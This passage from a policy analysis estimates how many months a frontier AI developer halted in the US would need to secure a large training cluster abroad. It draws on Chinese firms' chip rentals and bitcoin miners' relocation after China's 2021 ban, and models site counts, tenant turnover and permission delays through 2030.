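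Compliance may do little harm to Malaysia's economy. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a worst case from CIMB, a Malaysian bank, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of the capacity being built is postponed. Economic growth in 2027 would then be 0.19 percentage points lower. Malaysia gave way within two weeks over Chinese customers, which is another reason to doubt that it would shelter an American laboratory.

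Three people told Reuters that several Chinese companies approached data centre operators in November, before the rule, about reserving Nvidia capacity abroad. The companies feared that a scandal at Nvidia would lead Washington to tighten controls, according to the story, which Hindustan Times carried as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on 16 November. Anyone who started looking only when the scandal broke had days or weeks to find space, whereas the Jakarta deal took a year or more.

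### What the Chinese case says about a frontier developer

A company with money and an existing lease abroad can add several thousand chips within months. That is probably true of American and European developers too, so OpenAI, which already has contracts abroad, has an advantage over a rival that has none.

Much of the rest doesn't apply to a developer under a halt. The Chinese companies were short of chips, but no government had ordered them to stop, so their own data centres kept running and most of their staff could stay where they were. Renting a few thousand chips in Osaka and a few thousand more in Jakarta helped them because every addition eased the shortage. A developer under a halt would need its largest runs to fit on one site or a few closely linked ones. Datasection had about 15,000 Blackwell chips across its sites, which would take about 440 days to repeat Grok 4's run even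 if they worked as one cluster.

The Chinese companies also attracted less attention than a frontier laboratory would. Their landlords kept their names confidential, and the host government did not ask who they were. OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly move its main training run into a Johor data centre without Washington finding out, and the move might be tolerated for days rather than the 17 months the Chinese companies had.

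### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

The miners' case is closer in one respect, because their own government ordered them to stop. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle for a reward in new bitcoin. How quickly they solve it gives a rough measure of the mining power running worldwide, in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses a second. The machines' locations are harder to determine, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research institute at the University of Cambridge, estimates each country's share from a sample of miners.

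China's share of bitcoin mining was already shrinking before the 2021 ban, as The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* points out, but it was still about 46 per cent that April. The government cracked down in May and June, and world mining power fell from a peak of about 180 EH/s in mid-May to roughly half that in early July, about what one would expect if nearly every miner in China had switched off. It was back near its peak by December, about six months after the ban.

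Other countries' shares jumped at once. By the end of August the US had 35.4 per cent of the world total, up from 16.8 per cent in April, and Kazakhstan had 18.1 per cent, up from 8.2, according to Rauchs, who led the Cambridge centre's work on digital assets. These figures overstate how much computing moved. If China's 46 per cent had all shut down and nothing had changed elsewhere, the US share would still have risen to about 31 per cent and Kazakhstan's to about 15.

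Absolute figures are more informative, and they can be calculated from the centre's numbers for Canada. NewsBTC quotes these as 11.54 EH/s in August 2021 (9.55 per cent of the world total) and 12.15 EH/s in January 2022 (6.48 per cent). The world total therefore rose from about 121 EH/s to about 187 EH/s in five months, an increase of about 67 EH/s.

Much of that increase came from China. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that China's share in the centre's data was zero in July and roughly a fifth by the end of the year. In January it was 21.11 per cent, or about 40 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. If China was still at zero in August, its return accounts for about 60 per cent of the worldwide increase, and growth in the US accounts for the rest. The centre attributes the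 return to covert mining. It also suspects that some miners never left and hid their location over the summer until they felt safe.

Before the ban, miners outside China had about 97 of the 180 EH/s, and miners in China had about 83. By January the total outside China had risen by 51 to about 148 EH/s. Even if every added machine abroad had come from China, only about 60 per cent of the computing power that Chinese miners switched off would have been running abroad after seven months. The true share must be lower, since American companies were also buying new machines.

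### Why some miners could restart sooner

Miners with hosting contracts abroad probably resumed first. Under such a contract, a site owner supplies space, electricity and upkeep for the miner's machines. After the ban there were far more idle machines than places to plug them in. Miners with a contract only had to ship their machines, while the rest had to find a site, negotiate for power and perhaps wait for a transformer. This is an inference from how the business works, because the Cambridge figures do not separate miners by contract. Canada's figures are consistent with it but don't prove it. Canada already had a mining industry, but its mining power grew by only 5 per cent between August and January while the world total grew by 55 per cent, which could mean that its sites had little spare power.

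A frontier developer would face the same shortage of powered sites, but in most other ways its move would be harder. Each mining machine works alone, so an owner can scatter hundreds of them among small warehouses and earn money from the first one switched on. A training cluster can't be split up this way. The miners could also take their machines with them, which a US developer could not lawfully do without export permission. A developer would also struggle to stay and operate in secret, as some miners did, because analysts already watch large data centres by satellite and a cluster drawing 160 MW is much harder to hide than a shed of mining machines.

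### Whether two cases are enough

Two such different cases are weak evidence for any estimate of search time. They differed in cause (a shortage and a ban) and in whether the machines were rented or owned, and neither needed a frontier cluster. The evidence is also skewed towards success, because reporters hear about signed deals but would probably not hear about a developer that spent a year looking for chips in Johor and gave up. Conditions have also changed. Most of the Chinese deals date from 2024 and 2025, when Nvidia could still ship freely to South-East Asia, and Johor's rental space is now almost full.

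Given this objection, the two cases cannot be averaged into a number of months, but each supports a narrower conclusion. After seven months, at least 40 per cent of the miners' lost capacity had not reappeared abroad, even though their machines were portable and did not need to be linked, and no foreign power was trying to stop them. A developer that began its search only after an order, with no site reserved, should not expect to do better. The Chinese deals show that a customer can have thousands of chips delivered within weeks of an agreement when an operator has power ready and the manufacturer is free to sell. There is no public case yet of anyone securing a cluster of 73,000 chips abroad that quickly.

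## How many months the new sites take off the search

A developer with no foreign site that started looking at the end of 2026 would need about 18 months to get 200 MW of IT load in one place. It would need about 12 months if it started at the end of 2028, and about 5 if it started at the end of 2030. On these middle estimates, the new sites in the Gulf and Asia shorten the search by about 6 months by the end of 2028 and about 13 by the end of 2030. The reduction by 2028 could also be zero. It depends less on chip supply than on whether the companies that already rent the large foreign sites give them up.

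### The search formula

A developer can use a site once four waits have ended. It needs power, which here includes a finished building and cooling. It needs chips. It needs permission, meaning a contract with the operator, the host government's consent and any US licence. And if another company already rents the site, that company has to leave. The developer can work on all four at once, so the slowest decides when it gets in, and it will choose the site where that moment comes first:

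wait at one site = the longest of (power, chips, permission, tenant's departure)

search time = the shortest wait at any site

In an invented example, a developer can choose between two sites. Site A has power and chips, but permission takes 4 months and the current tenant will stay for another 18. Site B has no tenant, but power takes 20 months, chips 8 and permission 6. The waits at each site overlap, so A is ready in 18 months and B in 20, and the search takes 18. If Nvidia delivered chips to B tomorrow, the search would still take 18 months, because B would still lack power. Cutting B's power wait to 10 months would shorten the search to 10. Cutting it to 3 would shorten the search only to 8, because the developer would then be waiting for chips.

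The waits can't always overlap. A manufacturer can't ship chips until any required licence is granted, and the operators who supplied Chinese companies in Osaka and Jakarta committed money to chips only once they had a customer. If a six-month licence has to come before an eight-month delivery, the chips take 14 months, not 8. The formula therefore gives the shortest possible search for a given set of waits.

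### Four routes to a site

A developer can build a data centre from scratch, install chips in a finished building that has none, take over capacity that another company has contracted, or expand at a foreign site it already uses. Recent cases show roughly how long each option takes.

| Case | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, from announcement to planned opening | 200 MW | 19 months |
| Nebius at Oxagon, from agreement to first equipment | up to 50 MW | about 12 months |
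| Humain's Nvidia order, from deal to delivery | 50 MW | about 8 months |
| SpaceX's expansion of Colossus 2 | 210 MW | 3 months |
| Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1 | over 300 MW | under a month |

Building from nothing took the longest, even in Abu Dhabi, where two presidents broke ground and state companies supplied the power. The 19 months there run from May 2025 to the end of 2026, and the site has yet to open. A three-month delay would bring the total to 22 months, the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for projects in the UAE. The American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The same source estimates the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $8.8 billion for 200 MW. It also finds that a site typically draws 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so a developer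 that wanted 200 MW of IT load would need a connection of about 260 MW. If that required a new transmission line, the wait could be far longer. The International Energy Agency finds that renewable power plants take one to five years and that transmission can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

**Filling an empty building** is faster. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. SpaceX has been faster than that, equipping about 150 MW at Colossus 1 in 122 days and 210 MW at Colossus 2 in 91, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Barrientos in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*. Barrientos also warns that a lack of chips, cooling equipment, permits or grid approvals can delay the opening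 of a finished shell.

Getting the chips usually takes longer than fitting out the site. The National reported that Humain expanded its Nvidia order on 22 October, and according to EnterpriseAM the larger part, including 50 MW for an American customer, is due in mid-2027. That is a wait of about eight months for a quarter of the power in this example. A 200 MW site needs about 90,000 GB300s, equal to some 225,000 H100s, or about 1 per cent of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. An order this size would be a small part of world production by 2028, but demand has grown too, so a newcomer would still have to queue.

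Nebius's wait at Oxagon looks like only a year because most of the wait came before it joined the project. DataVolt and Neom agreed on the campus in early 2025, with a first phase reported for 2028, according to a project list compiled by Epoch AI. The time from that agreement to Nebius's first equipment is more than two and a half years. New sites shorten a search in the same way, since a developer that arrives late skips the years others spent on land and power.

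**Taking over contracted capacity** can be the fastest route. In early May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* (Hürriyet Daily News) puts access at the end of May, and *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* (The Decoder) also reports a wait of less than a month.

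No outside tenant had to leave, however. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX therefore had a large cluster to spare. Both companies were American, and no government objected.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs to May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Reuters' reading of the filings, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). If contracts abroad have similar terms, a newcomer could get a site in three months by persuading its tenant to give notice. The site owner may not have the same right to end the contract, so the newcomer might need the tenant's agreement as well as the operator's.

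A frontier developer could probably afford to buy out an existing tenant. At $3 per chip per hour, roughly what Firmus's customers in Batam seem to be paying, 90,000 GB300s cost about $200 million a month, or about $7 billion for an entire three-year contract. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade, by the same filings. But the tenant would have to replace the computing in a market where, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, demand far outstrips supply and AI companies will pay almost any price. It would want compensation for the business it lost in the meantime, which could be much more than the rent.

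**Expanding at a site already in use** is possible only for developers that rent space abroad. On the target schedule, Stargate UAE adds 250 MW every quarter, so its tenant would wait three months for the next block. On the slower schedule used for the middle capacity forecast, that block opens in October 2028, 22 months from now. The developer's existing space is more useful than its place in the queue, because the developer can move training there at once if the chips and network suit the job.

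### A search for 200 MW

The example assumes a developer that is not yet a tenant at any foreign data centre and whose home government fails to stop it leaving. The developer wants 200 MW of GB300s in one place, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 73 days. The waits below are in months and are the same at all three dates. Only the number of sites changes.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
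|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and building, from nothing | 13 | 22 | 34 | OpenAI's Abilene site; Carnegie's UAE estimate; the same plus a year of war delay |
| Fitting out an empty building | 3 | 5 | 5 | Colossus 2; Epoch AI's standard assumption |
| Delivery of new chips | 4 | 8 | 15 | Half of Humain's wait; Humain's wait; the Jakarta deal |
| Permission, with new chips | 1 | 6 | 12 | The July rule's 35-day procedure; G42's wait for approval; G42's wait for its first chips |
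| Permission, with installed chips | 1 | 3 | 6 | Judgement |
| Average stay of a large tenant | 36 | 36 | 72 | Anthropic's contract with SpaceX; Firmus's in Batam |

The last row converts the number of foreign sites into a wait. Suppose that each large tenant stays for 36 months on average and that tenants leave independently of one another. The developer's average wait for a tenant to leave is then 36 months divided by the number of tenants, which gives 36 months with one tenant, 18 with two, and four and a half with eight. The minimum wait in the example is the three months' notice.

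Johor may already have one site that counts. Epoch AI estimated that DayOne's Nusajaya campus there held the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in April 2026 and projected 490,000 by October, about twice the first part of Stargate UAE. If these figures are right, the campus could repeat Grok 4's training run before a site in Abu Dhabi or Batam could. Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on a site's power and the best-selling chips, so its figures would be too high if many of the halls held ordinary servers. It does not name the campus's user. The middle case counts Nusajaya as one 200 MW site, and the low case counts it as two such sites.

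The other counts follow the capacity forecast, so the high-capacity case gives the low search time. The first phase of Stargate UAE counts as one tenant because OpenAI is due to use all of it. Later Abu Dhabi capacity counts as separate 250 MW sites, and Batam counts once it passes 200 MW. Saudi Arabia adds one site by 2030 in the middle case and two in the low search-time case. The counts exclude OpenAI's two Malaysian sites because their size is unknown.

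| Large foreign sites | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low search time: rented / empty | 3 / 0 | 6 / 1 | 14 / 1 |
| Middle: rented / empty | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 8 / 1 |
| High search time: rented / empty | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

An empty building is most likely in Saudi Arabia, where Humain has borrowed for a 1 GW grid connection but for only 25 MW of chips. Humain plans to sign customers before it builds, which makes an empty building there less likely.

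| Search time in months | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case: build from nothing | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Middle case: fill an empty building | none available | none available | 8 |
| Middle case: take over from a tenant | 18 | 12 | 5 |
| **Shortest route, middle case** | **18** | **12** | **5** |
| Shortest route, low case | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Shortest route, high case | 34 | 34 | 24 |

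By the end of 2028, the search is 8 months shorter than today in the low case, 6 months shorter in the middle case and no shorter in the high case. By the end of 2030, it is 9, 13 and 10 months shorter, respectively. The search shortens less by 2030 in the low case than in the middle one because it is already short today and can't fall below the notice period. In the middle case, the whole reduction comes from new sites. If none opened after 2026, there would still be two large tenants in 2030 and the search would still take 18 months.

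Two of the assumptions are probably too favourable to the developer. The first is that it wins every site that comes free, although other AI companies would bid too. The second is that tenants leave at random. Most contracts at new sites will have started in 2026 or later and will run for several years, so few of those tenants are likely to leave in 2027. A search starting at the end of 2026 may therefore take closer to the 22 months needed to build from nothing, and the saving by 2030 may be a few months larger.

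The example also leaves out Europe and other regions. Epoch AI expects a campus at Sines in Portugal, which Microsoft uses, to hold 470,000 H100 equivalents by September 2027. One more tenant of that size would cut the middle search at the end of 2028 from 12 months to 9, but that reduction would not come from the Gulf or Asia.

### A search for the largest cluster

A developer that insisted on matching the world's largest cluster would need more power the longer it took to build. The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, faster than the yearly doubling assumed so far. At that rate, the record would grow from about 1 GW in November 2026 to almost 6 GW by the end of 2028.

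The gap in computing power is similar. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach the equivalent of 2 million H100s in January 2028, well ahead of the middle capacity case. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is due to have 3.7 million that month. By the last quarter of 2028, the largest site could be one in New Mexico for OpenAI with 5.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, although SemiAnalysis expects that site a year later. Even on Epoch AI's schedule, the best foreign site would have about two-fifths of the leader's computing power.

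The search ends only if the leaders stop growing. Suppose they stop at the 2.3 GW that Microsoft plans in Wisconsin. A developer building abroad might reach its first gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest time in Epoch AI's data. If it then added 250 MW a quarter, the pace G42 is aiming for, the remaining 1.3 GW would take another 16 months, for a total of 28 months.

| Decision | Largest cluster at that date | Largest foreign site, middle case | Search time (low / middle / high) |
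|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | about 1 GW | 0.2 GW | 28 months / no end / no end |
| End of 2028 | 2.3 to 4.1 GW | 0.45 GW | 28 months / no end / no end |
| End of 2030 | 2.3 to 16.6 GW | 1 GW | 28 months / no end / no end |

The low figure doesn't improve with time, because the only foreign site of 1 GW would have a single tenant. Waiting for that tenant to leave would take 36 months on average, longer than building a new site. In the middle and high cases, the leaders' capacity keeps doubling each year, while a campus that grows by 250 MW a quarter adds only 1 GW a year, so the gap widens. SpaceX says it can build 10 GW in 2027, ten times G42's target pace, and SemiAnalysis thinks this is possible if power, permits and chips arrive on time.

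For a relocating developer, 2027 might be the least bad year to be abroad. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year, so the leaders' largest sites will barely grow for a few months. But the first part of Stargate UAE has only about a sixth of Colossus 2's computing power, and no building programme could close that gap in a year.

### Changing one assumption at a time

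The table changes one part of the middle case for 200 MW and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the middle case | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 | 5 |
| New chips arrive at once | 18 | 12 | 5 |
| Building from nothing takes 13 months | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Large tenants stay for six years | 22 | 22 | 8 |
| Nusajaya has no large AI cluster | 22 | 18 | 5 |
| Only as many sites open as in the high case | 22 | 18 | 12 |
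| Permission takes a year | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| A tenant agrees to sell at once | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Faster chip deliveries do not shorten the search, because the developer's best route at every date is a site that already has chips. Faster construction shortens it today but not later, when takeovers are quicker than any construction project.

A year's wait for permission, by contrast, makes no difference to the search in 2026 or 2028, when the developer would be waiting on a tenant for at least that long, but it more than doubles the search in 2030. As the number of sites grows, the length of the search comes to depend more on governments and operators than on the supply of buildings.

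The last row is the strongest reason to doubt that new sites shorten the search. A developer that found a willing seller today would have its 200 MW after 90 days' notice, and more sites couldn't make that faster. Such sellers may appear in Johor after mid-February, when data centres with large Chinese customers will need a US licence. A developer looking then could find space much sooner than in the middle case.

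Larger shocks change the figures more:

| Shock | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tenant leaves and no building stands empty | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Washington stops new chips when the search begins | 18 | 12 | 5 |
| Washington stops new chips in early 2027 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Attacks close every Gulf site | 24 | 18 | 18 |

If the new sites are full, they save no time, because the developer would have to build from nothing, and that takes as long in 2030 as it does now. The market is already close to this point. Johor's rental space is more than 99 per cent full, and customers have already leased the almost 700 MW that Khazna has running or under construction in the UAE. The middle case is shorter only because it assumes that even a full market has some turnover.

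The effect of a US cut-off depends mostly on its timing. If Washington withdrew licences on the day the developer started looking, it would close the two routes that need new chips but leave the faster one open. If it withdrew them in early 2027, chips would stop reaching sites that had not yet opened, and a developer looking in 2030 would find the same two large tenants as today. In either case, the developer would have no route if the sites were full. A refusal by the host governments, which have strong reasons to keep Washington satisfied, would also leave it with none.

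In the table's case of renewed attacks, no developer would use or build a site in the Gulf. The shortest building time would then be 24 months, Firmus's figure for its unfinished sites in Asia and the Pacific, and the remaining large tenants would be in Johor and Batam. A shorter conflict might damage only a few sites, but The Straits Times reported that Amazon's repairs were unfinished after six months, longer than the entire five-month search in the middle case for 2030. The UAE's security review mainly threatens the Abu Dhabi sites planned after the first phase, which account for four of the eight large tenants in that case. Without those sites, the search would take eight months instead of five, because the quickest route would then be to fill an empty building.

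### When the search stops being the longest part

There are fewer figures for the other jobs in the relocation window. Using the invented figures from the start, two months for bring-up and three for moving people, the search is still the longest job in the middle case at the end of 2030, but only by a month or two. In the low case, the search takes no more time than moving people by then.

Bring-up could take longer than two months. SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1 came from linking machines it owned and had built itself, and a newcomer would know its host's machines less well. If the developer had to replace a network meant for serving users with one fit for training, it might repeat much of the work that Epoch AI's 150-day assumption covers. Bring-up would then take about five months, and around the end of 2030 the search would stop being the longest part of the window. After that, further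 sites would bring the restart forward very little. The date would depend on engineers, visas and software, so a government could slow the move more by delaying people than by closing data centres.

### Developers that are already abroad

These figures leave out OpenAI, the developer most likely to relocate, which already has contracts in Abu Dhabi and Malaysia. Epoch AI lists it as the only user of Stargate UAE, and OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making progress on the infrastructure there. Once the first 200 MW is running, OpenAI won't need to search for a site for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The new sites will therefore shorten its search by the full 18 months by some time in 2027, compared with 6 months by the end of 2028 for a company without a tenancy.

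That holds as long as OpenAI can keep the site. If Washington ended the tenancy as well as halting training at home, OpenAI would have to search like any other developer, with one fewer large site to choose from. In the middle case, that search would take 22 months at the end of 2026, 18 at the end of 2028 and about 5 at the end of 2030. If OpenAI thought it had a 50% chance of losing the site, its expected search at the end of 2028 would be 9 months, half of 18.
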